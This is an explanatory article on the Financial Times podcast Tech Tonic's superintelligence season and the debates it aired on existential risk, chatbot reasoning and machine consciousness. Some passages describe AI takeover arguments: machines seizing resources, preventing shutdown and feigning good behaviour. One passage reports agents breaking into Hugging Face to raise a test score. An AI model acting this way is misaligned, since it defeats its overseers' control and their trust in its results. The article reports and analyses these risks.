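# The Financial Times podcast Tech Tonic on superintelligence and the AI race

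## The podcast and its seasons on AI

*Tech Tonic* is the technology podcast of the Financial Times (FT). In November and December 2023, FT journalists John Thornhill and Madhumita Murgia presented a five-part season called "Superintelligent AI". Superintelligence means artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, which nobody had built at the time. The season's fifteen outside guests disagreed about whether anyone could build it, how dangerous it would be and whether it was desirable. In 2026 the podcast returned to the subject with a season about the companies competing to build the most capable AI.

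### From single interviews to seasons

The FT announced the podcast on 25 October 2016, with the first episode due on 2 November. Thornhill and correspondents around the world were to talk to scientists, entrepreneurs and academics about how technology changes the way people live, work and think. The format hardly changed for more than four years, with one journalist talking, usually to one guest, for roughly 20 to 35 minutes. *Explore every episode of FT Tech Tonic*, My Podcast Data's listing of the feed, lists a wide range of interviews, including Tim Berners-Lee on the web he invented, the Nobel laureate Frances Arnold on engineering enzymes and the co-founder of Dropbox on his start in business.

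Tech Tonic often covered AI in these years, mostly as a product or a research tool. But it addressed the worry behind the 2023 season within three months of the podcast's launch. On 1 February 2017 Richard Waters, the FT's West Coast editor, interviewed Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who was among the first researchers to warn publicly about the dangers of AI. They discussed the state of the field and how engineers should design machines to avoid those dangers. Russell was the only guest in the episode, which ran for nearly 25 minutes.

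From 2021 the FT organised the podcast into seasons, each on one theme. Thornhill presented a five-part season on AI between June and August that year. It opened with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI company DeepMind, and Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's team on the ethics of AI. Later episodes covered the energy AI systems consume and their use in war. The trailer mentioned weapons, surveillance and the biases that people build into AI without noticing, but not superintelligence. The fears in 2021 concerned what people were already doing with AI, in sharp contrast to the season two years later.

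Three seasons followed in 2022, none of them on AI. James Kynge, the paper's global China editor, covered the technology rivalry between the United States and China. The columnist Jemima Kelly examined cryptocurrency as a declared sceptic, and Pilita Clark, who writes about climate, looked at technologies such as carbon capture and nuclear fusion.

### The presenters

Thornhill became the FT's first innovation editor in January 2016. According to The Drum's *Financial Times appoints first ever innovation editor to maximise digital presence* (2016), he was to oversee the comment team and work with the product, data, audio and video teams on how the paper used technology to distribute its journalism. His writing has since become more prominent. Slush's *John Thornhill*, a speaker's biography from the Helsinki start-up conference, mentions a weekly column on the impact of technology and Sifted,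 the FT-backed site he founded about European start-ups. He was previously the paper's deputy editor and news editor.

Murgia's post was much newer. Tobitt (2023), in *FT creates AI editor role to lead coverage on new tech*, reported her appointment as the paper's first artificial intelligence editor on 8 February 2023, ten weeks after the release of ChatGPT. She was to lead reporting on the business, policy and science of AI, and to develop the coverage with Murad Ahmed, the technology news editor, who would present the 2026 season. She had already worked on the podcast in January 2017, when, as European technology correspondent, she interviewed the software pioneer Stephanie Shirley. Her first book, *Code Dependent*, is about the effects of AI on ordinary people in nine countries, according to SXSW London's *Madhumita Murgia*, so one of the two people questioning the guests about superintelligence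 had spent much of her time on how existing systems affect people.

### The four seasons of 2023

Thornhill and Murgia first presented a season together in March and April 2023, with six episodes on quantum computers. These machines use the physics of very small particles to perform calculations that ordinary computers cannot. The season began with "Q-Day", the day when a quantum computer could break the encryption that protects the internet. From late June to early August, Elaine Moore, deputy editor of the FT's Lex column, presented six episodes on social media, asking whether the large platforms had passed their peak.

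The third season came out all at once on 19 September. In its two episodes, Thornhill and the producer Persis Love asked whether AI could help people "translate" the sounds of whales, bats and other animals, and what would follow if it did. The FT also released a full interview the same day with Karen Bakker, the Canadian scientist whose book had inspired the series and who had died that August. The season covered biologists' use of the same kind of technology that powers ChatGPT, and its ethical questions concerned what humans might do to animals.

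Only the last season of the year, "Superintelligent AI", was about the risks of AI itself. In the 31 October trailer, *Coming soon*, Murgia and Thornhill (2023) asked whether superintelligent AI would bring existential risk or "a new renaissance", whether it would be ethical to build conscious AI, and how intelligent the machines really were. Of the five episodes, all but the fourth address one of these questions. The fourth is about the beliefs of the people who want to build such machines.

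### The terms

Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), matches people across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence would be far more capable than that. The difference matters because someone can expect human-level AI within years and still doubt that superintelligence would follow soon, or at all.

The FT's episode notes don't consistently distinguish human-level AI from superintelligence. In the notes to the opening episode of *Superintelligent AI*, Murgia and Thornhill ask how close human-level AI is and, separately, whether superintelligent AI endangers humanity. The notes from a week later link the existential threat to human-level AI, and the notes to the last episode describe the whole season as a series on artificial general intelligence. Two guests could therefore seem to disagree about danger when they had different kinds of AI in mind.

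An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The second part includes futures in which people survive, such as under a worldwide tyranny that no one could ever overthrow. The definition excludes many serious harms from which societies can recover, such as a biased hiring program or a wave of fraud.

A large language model learns from vast amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. It computes a probability for every word fragment that might come next, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. Chatbots such as ChatGPT produce their answers this way, after further training to make the answers more useful. In 2023 people accepted that this method worked surprisingly well, but they disputed whether it amounted to thinking and whether more of it would lead to human-level AI.

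### The five episodes

The notes to all five episodes are on one page of Acast, the company that hosts the podcast. The page is titled *Behind the Money is back!* after a trailer for another Financial Times podcast. The questions in the table summarize those notes, and the affiliations are as of 2023.

| Episode | Date (2023) | Length (min:sec) | Question | Guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The Doomers | 14 November | 28:47 | How close is human-level AI, and does superintelligent AI pose an existential risk? | Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of generative AI; Yann LeCun, Meta; Eliezer Yudkowsky, Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
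| 2. The Utopians | 21 November | 24:48 | Why do AI companies build machines that they fear, and how should governments regulate them? | Jack Clark, Anthropic; Dan Hendrycks, Center for AI Safety; Yann LeCun; Emily Bender, University of Washington |
| 3. Can chatbots think? | 28 November | 28:36 | Are systems such as ChatGPT really intelligent? | Emily Bender; Pablo Arredondo, CaseText (AI tools for lawyers); Melanie Mitchell, Santa Fe Institute; Konstantine Arkoudas, who had worked on Amazon's Alexa |
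| 4. Transhumanism etc. | 5 December | 25:59 | Which ideas drive the pursuit of human-level AI? | Anders Sandberg, Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford; Connor Leahy, Conjecture (an AI safety company); Timnit Gebru, Distributed AI Research Institute |
| 5. Conscious Machines | 12 December | 26:27 | Could AI become conscious, and what would people then owe it? | Eugenia Kuyda, Replika (companion chatbots); Anil Seth, University of Sussex; Henry Shevlin, Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Cambridge |

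Some of the titles use unfamiliar terms. "Doomer" is an informal and often dismissive name for someone who thinks advanced AI may well destroy humanity. Transhumanism is the belief that people should use technology to improve the human condition, by living longer or becoming smarter. The fourth episode traces one branch of it, the Extropians, a group of futurists from the early 1990s.

The season lasts two and a quarter hours. LeCun and Bender each appear twice, so the 15 guests make 17 appearances. If the time were divided evenly, each appearance would last less than eight minutes, including the presenters' narration, which is about a third of the time Russell had in 2017. A season like this can present more positions side by side than an interview can, but it gives each guest little time to develop an argument, and several of the arguments about superintelligence have many steps.

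Six of the guests came from companies or had made their names there, six from universities and research institutes, and three from small non-profit organisations. The guests included nobody from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, or Google DeepMind, and no ministers, legislators or regulators, although "The Utopians" deals with regulation. LeCun and Bender both speak in that episode, and neither shared the fear of extinction. LeCun thought engineers could keep AI systems under control, and Bender thought talk of superintelligence distracted from real harms.

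### The weeks around the season

The third episode, on whether chatbots think, came out on 28 November 2023, two days before the first anniversary of ChatGPT's release by OpenAI. Over that year, heads of government took up a question that had previously occupied a small number of researchers and futurists. On 1 and 2 November 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, hosted governments, AI companies and researchers at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, for a summit on the safety of the most advanced AI. The FT released the season's trailer the day before the summit began. It was also selling places at its own conference, the Future of AI summit, which began the day after the first episode came out, and the episode's notes included an invitation to register.

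On Friday 17 November, three days after "The Doomers" was released, OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. "The Utopians", which discusses why AI companies build what they fear, followed on the Tuesday, with a link in its notes to the FT's account of OpenAI's "dramatic weekend". When the episode came out that morning, OpenAI, the best-known of these companies, had no settled leader. The company announced an agreement on Altman's return late that night in California, and he was back by the third episode.

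The last of these events came on 8 December, when negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a political agreement on the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The final text and the formal votes were still to come. "Conscious Machines" appeared four days after the agreement, and its notes link to the FT's report of the deal.

Murgia and Thornhill announced the season's main questions before the Bletchley Park summit and well before Altman's dismissal, and the episodes kept to those questions rather than following the news. The week's events are most visible in the lists of further reading, which include the FT's reporting on OpenAI for each of the first four episodes and its account of the weekend of Altman's dismissal for the second and third.

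### The 2026 season and the texts

In 2026 Ahmed presented "The battle of the AI labs". The Financial Times lists five weekly episodes, from 6 May to 3 June, on Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI and Meta. Thornhill returned as a guest to discuss Anthropic, and Murgia to discuss Google DeepMind.

The FT published transcripts of every episode of both seasons on FT.com, its subscription site, and the episode notes are free to read on Acast and other podcast services. The Center for Genetics and Society, a Californian non-profit that follows human biotechnology, reproduces the opening of the transcript of "Transhumanism etc.", which gives a fair idea of the podcast's method. Murgia introduces Sandberg, he describes his work in a couple of sentences, she tells the listener why people like him see powerful AI as the key to the evolution of the species, and he explains what an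 Extropian is, with no one in the passage arguing against him. By the end of 2023, most of the guests had also written about the same questions in research papers, essays and open letters, which set out their reasoning at greater length than a segment of a few minutes allows.

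## Whether superintelligent AI could destroy humanity

The guests in "The Doomers" were Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton for their work on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI. By 2023, Bengio and LeCun disagreed publicly about whether that work could end in catastrophe. Yudkowsky had been warning about superintelligence for more than two decades, according to the episode notes by Murgia and Thornhill. Each guest had argued his position at length elsewhere: Yudkowsky in an essay and a magazine article, Bengio in two posts on his website, and LeCun in an interview for the podcast that the FT published in October 2023.

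### Why Yudkowsky expects extinction

Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, which is on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), begins with the goals of a very capable machine. He treats intelligence as skill at finding the means to an end. That skill works for any end, so a machine doesn't become kind by becoming smarter. Very different ends also call for many of the same means. In the standard example, a machine built to make as many paperclips as possible can make more with extra money, materials and computing power, and none once somebody switches it off. It therefore has reasons to gather resources and prevent its own shutdown, although nobody gave it either aim. AI researchers call this instrumental convergence. Yudkowsky and his colleagues tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people switch it off but wouldn't try to get itself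 switched off.

The danger would be much smaller if developers could reliably choose a machine's goals. They train a neural network by repeatedly adjusting it so that its outputs score better on some measure. Yudkowsky points out that the score depends only on behaviour, and that many different goals could produce the same good behaviour during training. His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured only passing on genes, yet people came to want other things and, once they had the technology, invented contraception.

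Yudkowsky also thinks training shapes beliefs better than it shapes goals. If a machine has a false belief, its predictions fail and training corrects it. If it has the wrong goal but behaves well on every training example, training doesn't correct the goal. He therefore expects a machine's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour does. A machine that understood its position might behave well on purpose until it no longer had to.

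He acknowledges that evolution is only one case. Training a neural network also differs from natural selection in many ways. He replies that no other process like training has ever produced general intelligence. That is a good reason to take the problem seriously, but a single case gives little idea of how likely AI is to turn out the same way.

Engineers usually solve such problems by failing and trying again. Yudkowsky thinks they would have only one chance here, and that this accounts for most of the danger. Developers can learn a lot from weak systems, but the lessons have to work on the first system strong enough to kill everyone, and some problems may not show up before then. For instance, a machine that would overpower its makers if it could has no reason to try until it expects to succeed. He doesn't think the problem is impossible. If people had a textbook from a hundred years in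 the future, with all the simple methods that work, he thinks they could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months. But he doesn't think careful developers can gain the time to find those methods by holding back, because others would reach the same capability within a couple of years.

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in TIME in March 2023 that the most likely result of building superhuman AI, under anything like current conditions, was the death of everyone on Earth. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide stop to large training runs, with governments willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. An open letter that month called for a six-month pause, but he refused to sign it because he thought that was too little.

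### What changed Bengio's mind

Bengio did sign the letter. He had known for years of the argument that people might lose control of superhuman AI, and had read a draft of *Human Compatible*, the 2019 book by Stuart Russell, who was the podcast's guest in 2017. He had accepted the argument but thought the problem was far in the future.

In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), Bengio explained that he first looked for mistakes in ChatGPT and found some, but within a month or two he was more struck by how well it performed. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, reasoned better still. He thought OpenAI had probably changed little in the design and had mainly used more computing power, longer training and more or better data. Bengio was working on ways to give neural networks deliberate reasoning, the main ability he thought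 they lacked. He had expected human-level AI to take 20 to 100 years, but now thought it would take 5 to 20, with 90% confidence.

He also did not expect progress to stop at the human level. People pass on knowledge through speech at about 39 bits per second, whereas computers can share trillions of learned values directly. Many copies of a system can therefore learn in parallel and pool the results. When he turned to the research on AI safety, he concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

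Bengio doesn't claim to know that this will end badly. In June 2023 Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, asked readers to put their own probabilities on four statements. A is that within ten years people will know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford. B is that someone will then order it to do something catastrophic. C is that someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with human ones. D is that existing defences will hold anyway. The risk of catastrophe is then roughly

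P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

If B and C are independent, the middle term is the chance that at least one of them happens. Bengio left the numbers to the reader. A fairly optimistic reader might choose 50% for A, 20% each for B and C, and 90% for D, which gives a risk of 1.8%. Lowering D to 50% raises the risk to 9%. Bengio wants precautions at either figure because the possible loss is so large. In a later interview with Robert Wiblin, he said that even a 1% chance of something going very badly wrong was unacceptable.

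He cites the physicists of 1939 as a precedent. Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at 10% and thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility. Leo Szilard thought the conservative course was to assume the reaction would happen and prepare for it. Bengio sides with Szilard on how to act, and describes regulation as a kind of insurance policy in Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, an interview from autumn 2023.

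Yudkowsky and Bengio both fear losing control of AI, but they would put very different numbers into the formula. Yudkowsky's essay implies a value for D close to zero. Bengio thinks being certain of doom is as unjustified as dismissing the risk as science fiction, and he told Obsolete that he didn't know whether a loss of control would mean extinction. He also worries that people will misuse AI or deliberately give it a drive to survive, a danger that would remain even if researchers solved the technical problem.

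Bengio is also more hopeful about safer designs. He is quite confident that researchers could build a superhuman machine that answers questions but has no goals of its own. He concedes that someone could turn it into an agent by adding a little software, so societies would still need rules about who may build what. Yudkowsky objects that safe but limited systems wouldn't stop somebody else from building a dangerous one.

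### Why LeCun was not worried

LeCun agreed that machines would one day surpass people in most fields. He told the Financial Times that he found the prospect exciting because humans would control the machines. The episode notes link to the interview under the headline "AI will never threaten humans, says top AI scientist".

LeCun thinks people who fear a takeover confuse intelligence with ambition. If the smartest people wanted to dominate others, he said, Albert Einstein would have been rich and powerful. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview from the same year, he said the urge to dominate evolved in social species that live in hierarchies. Orangutans, which are smart but not social, don't have it. LeCun had already argued in *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019) that AI never needed to evolve and so never developed a survival instinct.

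He also thought the alarm was far too early. He told the FT that the language models of 2023 did not understand how the world works and could not plan or really reason. He told TIME that they were an off-ramp from the highway to truly intelligent machines. A 17-year-old can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, but no self-driving car could. He thought human-level AI would take several conceptual breakthroughs, and he saw little point in debating existential risk or regulating against it before anyone had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat.

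Once there is such a design, LeCun expects engineers to make it safe as they made aircraft safe. Airliners became safe through decades of careful refinement, and nobody in 1960 would have put a thousand people on the first transatlantic jet without testing it. He proposes hard-wiring certain objectives into an AI system so that it cannot produce an output that violates them, whatever its task. He compares writing these guardrails to designing laws for people, and thinks it is easier than his critics suppose.

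### Do dangerous goals emerge unasked?

LeCun is right that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. Yudkowsky's institute accepted this in its *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014), which says that machines without an evolutionary history like ours have no reason to lust for power. The worry is that they could meet nearly any goal better with more resources. The website of Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that a superintelligence would want to survive even without an instinct for self-preservation, because its goals would probably go unmet if it didn't survive. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport quotes a comparison Yudkowsky made while discussing the book: people who build a skyscraper on top of an ant heap aren't trying to kill the ants. The examples of Einstein and the orangutans therefore don't answer Yudkowsky's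 argument.

LeCun's guardrails would be an answer if engineers could write them. He and Bengio both compare writing them to making laws. LeCun finds it reassuring that people already write laws to govern one another, but Bengio notes that companies find loopholes in those laws all the time, and that more powerful companies find more of them. A measure that seems to capture what people want often stops doing so once a system tries hard to maximise it, and Bengio expects even a small mismatch to matter more as the system becomes more intelligent.

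In 2023 this was hard to test, because chatbots mostly answered a question and stopped. Agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, are a better test. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that in July 2026 agents OpenAI was evaluating coordinated on an unauthorised message board and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They broke in to get a better score, and nobody had to give them an urge to dominate for this to happen. This counts against LeCun's confidence, but it is weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's full argument, because cheating on a test is very different from resisting shutdown or seeking power over people.

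### Could people correct the errors in time?

LeCun's comparison with aircraft leaves out the thousands of passengers who died while people learned to make flying safe, as TIME's editors pointed out in a note added to his interview. After each crash, investigators could look for the cause, but Yudkowsky worries about an AI failure that leaves nobody alive to do so. LeCun doesn't expect such a failure because he thinks engineers will test and refine their designs before anyone depends on them.

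Bengio thinks the risk depends a lot on how fast AI improves. If it improves slowly, societies have a chance to adapt. He is most concerned that someone could run a new algorithm on the huge computing resources already available and produce a sudden jump in intelligence. It might then be hard to shut the system down, because software is easy to copy, people might not notice how capable the system had become, and those who depended on it might resist switching it off.

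People discovered and investigated the break-in of July 2026, as LeCun would expect. But Yudkowsky also expects weaker systems to fail in ways that people survive, so the incident does little to settle this part of the disagreement. A better test would be whether the remedies developers find now still work on much more capable systems, though nobody could run that test safely if Yudkowsky is right.

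### How near is human-level AI?

Bengio's estimate was earlier than was typical at the time. In the largest survey of machine-learning researchers on existential risk, from 2023, the median respondent gave even odds of human-level AI by 2047, according to Obsolete. That was 13 years sooner than in a similar survey a year before. The median respondent also saw at least a 5% chance that such AI would lead to an existential catastrophe, so concern extended beyond a few well-known figures.

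Later forecasts put a major step towards superintelligence only a few years away. The AI Futures Project, which regularly publishes forecasts of AI progress, tracks a milestone called the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. The group's original model relied on METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks AI can handle. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The next update, later that year, brought the dates forward only slightly.

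Bengio's range runs from 2028 to 2043, counted from August 2023. Kokotajlo's date for the automated coder falls at the early end, though an AI that can replace software engineers might not match people at most other intellectual tasks.

LeCun's criticism of language models' ability to plan has held up poorly. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were built on the kind of technology he had called an off-ramp, and they coordinated an attack over several days, which is hard to do without planning. The attack shows much less about whether they understand the physical world, which was the other half of his criticism.

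None of the three guests has changed sides. The title of Yudkowsky's 2025 book is as blunt as his article in TIME. Bengio repeated his warnings in *The Catastrophic Risks of AI* (2025), a TED talk that also proposed a safer path, and has since warned the UN Security Council about uncontrolled AI. LeCun told TIME in 2024 that AI was still very far from the human level. He was still talking about the limits of language models as he stepped down from Meta, in a later FT interview with Heikkilä, *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*. By May 2026 he was also objecting to predictions of a jobs apocalypse, which he said were making high-school students depressed, according to Angelo (2026) in *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*.

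## Whether chatbots think or could be conscious

Yudkowsky's argument requires only a machine that is very good at reaching its goals, not one that understands the world as people do or feels anything. The third and fifth episodes, "Can chatbots think?" and "Conscious Machines", are about understanding and feeling. Both bear on the risk from AI, because a chatbot that only appears to reason is unlikely to outwit anyone, and people would have duties towards a machine that could suffer as well as reasons to fear it.

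In the notes to the third episode, Murgia and Thornhill write that models such as GPT-4 appear to use human-level cognitive abilities when they work on legal problems or write essays. Arredondo's company built a product on those abilities. Arkoudas and Mitchell tested GPT-4's reasoning and found it very weak. Bender thought that even good answers would not show understanding.

### Learning from text alone

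Training improves a language model's guesses about the next fragment of text by penalising poor ones. The penalty is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the fragment that actually came next. The penalty is 0.69 if p was 50% and 4.6 if it was 1%. It depends only on text and doesn't refer to the world. But some text is hard to predict without knowing something about its subject. Being able to add, for instance, helps a model finish a line of arithmetic.

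Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. They define form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page or sounds, and meaning as the relation between a form and what the speaker intends to convey, which is usually about something outside language. In their view, text contains only form, so training on more of it doesn't help.

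Their thought experiment has two English speakers, A and B, alone on separate islands, who exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at spotting patterns, and in time it can predict how B will reply. It then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well, and when A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it can reply with praise because it has seen B praise other things. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for help in making a weapon. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so it can't say anything useful.

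Bender and Koller think the reply about the catapult succeeds only because A makes sense of it herself. Bender later said the same of chatbots in a public debate, according to the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks*. She called it an extraordinary claim that language models understand, and said nobody could verify it while companies hid the relevant data.

The octopus story also implies a prediction about behaviour, which has held up poorly. Bender and Koller put the bear emergency to GPT-2, a 2019 model, and got useless replies. Later chatbots give sensible advice, partly because they have learned from a great deal of writing about bears, whereas the octopus saw only two people's messages.

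The claim about meaning is harder to test. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained a small model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity, and when they altered that activity, the model predicted moves that suited the altered board. So a system can learn some of the structure behind a text from the text alone. Bender could reply that the board is just another pattern in the moves, and that the model still doesn't know that anyone is playing a game. Bender and Koller limited their argument to systems trained on form alone, so it applies less clearly to the many newer models that also learn from pictures or from the results of running programs.

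### The bar exam

Pablo Arredondo co-founded CaseText, which in March 2023 launched an assistant for lawyers built on GPT-4. The assistant reviewed documents, searched for relevant cases and drafted research memos. That month he also published *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* with Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Shang Gao. Most US states use the Uniform Bar Exam to decide who may practise law. Half of its 400 points come from multiple-choice questions and the rest from essays and practical tasks. GPT-4 answered about 76% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 68% for the average human candidate and 49% for its predecessor. It scored about 297 in total, above the pass mark in every state that used the exam.

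OpenAI said that such a score placed GPT-4 around the top 10% of candidates. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2024), Eric Martínez found that this held only against people who sat the exam in February, many of whom had failed in July. Against July candidates, GPT-4 was below the 69th percentile. He estimated that it was at about the 62nd percentile among first-time candidates and the 48th among people who passed. On the essays alone, it was at about the 15th percentile among those who passed. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but questioned how Katz and his colleagues had graded the essays.

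GPT-4 passes on any of these figures, but it is less clear what this shows, because the model might have been trained on very similar questions. OpenAI had checked for overlap by searching the training data for three random 50-character strings from each question. Arkoudas (2023), in *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, objected that this check would miss reworded questions and was too weak for long questions like those in the bar exam.

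### Puzzles that GPT-4 failed

Arkoudas therefore wrote most of his 21 problems from scratch and altered the well-known ones. They ranged from arithmetic and counting to common sense and elementary logic, and GPT-4 solved none of them. He read its explanations as well as its answers, because he thinks reasoning means deriving the right answer for the right reasons.

One problem concerns a patient called Mable, whose heart rate was 75 at 9 a.m. and whose blood pressure was 120/80 at 7 p.m. She died at 11 p.m., and the question is whether she was alive at noon. She must have been, because her blood pressure shows she was alive at 7 p.m. and people don't come back from the dead. GPT-4 recognised that both readings showed she was alive when they were taken, but it answered that nobody could be certain about noon and recommended consulting a healthcare professional.

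Arkoudas acknowledges that people make mistakes too, but he says a competent person corrects them when someone points them out, whereas GPT-4 kept making them under repeated questioning. He concludes that GPT-4 was "utterly incapable of reasoning". That is a strong conclusion to draw from 21 problems that one person chose and no comparison group attempted. The results show that GPT-4 could fail badly on simple questions, but not how often it did.

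Unlike Bender, Arkoudas thought language models built genuine abstractions and were more than "stochastic parrots", the phrase that a 2021 paper by Bender and others made famous. But he shared her doubts about extinction. Less than three months before the Bletchley Park summit, he wrote that he wouldn't organise international conferences on whether such a system's reasoning threatened humanity.

Mitchell's tests were larger and included human participants. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) introduced 480 puzzles, each showing a few coloured grids before and after some change. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. There are 30 puzzles for each of 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside", and anyone who has grasped a concept should be able to solve most of its variations. People solved 91% of the puzzles, while GPT-4, which received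 the grids as tables of numbers, solved 25%.

The instructions in that test were very brief, which might have put GPT-4 at a disadvantage. In *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023) gave it fuller instructions, a solved example and the three guesses that people had been allowed. Its score rose only to 33%. On the 48 easiest puzzles, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images scored at most 25%, compared with 69% for the text version and 95% for people.

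Two years later the gap in the text version had closed. In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), Mitchell's team found that OpenAI's o3 solved 77% of the 480 puzzles on the first try, compared with 73% for people. The team also asked for the rule behind each answer. In one puzzle, the rule is to reduce a row of coloured cells to a single cell by keeping the colour in the middle. A human participant wrote that rule, but Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that you find the numbers that occur least often and, if there are several, take the second smallest.

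That rule can work by luck. In a row coded 2, 5, 7, every number occurs once and the second smallest, 5, is also in the middle. If the row is 5, 2, 7, the rule still gives 5, although the middle number is now 2. The numbers are arbitrary codes for colours, so their size should not matter. About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an incorrect rule or one that relied on an unintended pattern like this, compared with about 7% for people. The comparison is imperfect because the team could not classify about a fifth of the human rules. People also saw pictures rather than numbers, and might take similar shortcuts if they had to work from numbers.

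### Hard proofs and easy mistakes

The models in these tests are now old. Since 2024, AI labs have trained models to work through many intermediate steps before answering, rewarding them for results that a computer can check. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem in theoretical computer science. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, no fast algorithm can do even slightly better than the standard approximations, under the usual assumptions. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson reported that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contained a completely new construction. In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

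A language model can't retrieve a new construction from memory, so these proofs rule out the idea that such models only repeat their training text. The proofs also meet Arkoudas's standard of a right answer derived for the right reasons. OpenAI released its proof with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Arkoudas had limited his verdict to GPT-4, but he also thought it implausible that any language model would come to reason reliably.

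Bender's question about understanding remains open, because much of mathematical proof can be done by manipulating form. A proof checker applies rules to symbols and needs no concept of a prime number. If meaning requires an intention to convey something about the world, a correct proof doesn't show that its author had one. People who define understanding as the ability to use ideas correctly in new situations will consider the question settled. The disagreement is then about what "understanding" means, so further test results are unlikely to end it.

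The same generation of models still makes elementary mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, another for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to succeed four times across repeated attempts and close variants. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, shows consistent weaknesses of the same sort.

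Random mistakes would explain much of the drop from about 97% to 86%, because a model that is right 97% of the time would get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. The five best models also got at least one answer right in every group of related questions. By Arkoudas's test, their mistakes look more like slips than a missing ability, though lucky guesses may account for some of the correct answers.

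An AI may be able to prove a famous conjecture yet fail to count coffee mugs, which any person capable of the proof could do. An exam designed for people is therefore a poor guide to what else a machine can do. For the same reason, failures on easy questions are little reassurance to anyone worried about dangerous AI, since a system could be far better than people at hacking and still misread a neon sign.

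### Whether consciousness needs a living body

In the notes to "Conscious Machines", Murgia and Thornhill ask whether powerful AI will become sentient or whether consciousness requires a body. They link to a transcript of conversations between the engineer Blake Lemoine and a Google chatbot. Google put Lemoine on leave in 2022 after he claimed the chatbot was sentient. Such conversations are weak evidence of sentience, because a system trained on human writing will describe feelings as people do, whether or not it has any.

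The neuroscientist Anil Seth separates intelligence, which is about doing the right thing, from consciousness, which is about having experiences at all. People have both, but that doesn't mean a machine will start to have experiences as it becomes more intelligent.

In his book *Being You* (2021), Seth argues that people perceive the brain's best guess about the world, because the brain receives only signals from the senses and has to guess what is causing them. The brain also makes guesses about conditions inside the body, such as heartbeat and blood chemistry, and uses them to keep the body alive. In his view, emotions and the basic feeling of being someone are how this regulation feels from within. If he is right, experience is rooted in a living thing's need to stay alive. A language model also makes predictions, but it has no body to keep alive.

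Seth argues in a later prize-winning essay, *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. A computer can simulate a storm without anything getting wet, and simulating a brain might likewise produce no experience. The comparison holds only if consciousness is more like rain than like arithmetic, because a computer that simulates a calculation actually performs it.

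Functionalists think that consciousness, like arithmetic, depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. The philosopher David Chalmers defends this view by imagining that surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. The person would behave the same throughout. Chalmers finds it implausible that experience could fade while the person sincerely insisted that nothing had changed. Seth doubts that such chips are possible even in principle, because what neurons do is tied to how they stay alive.

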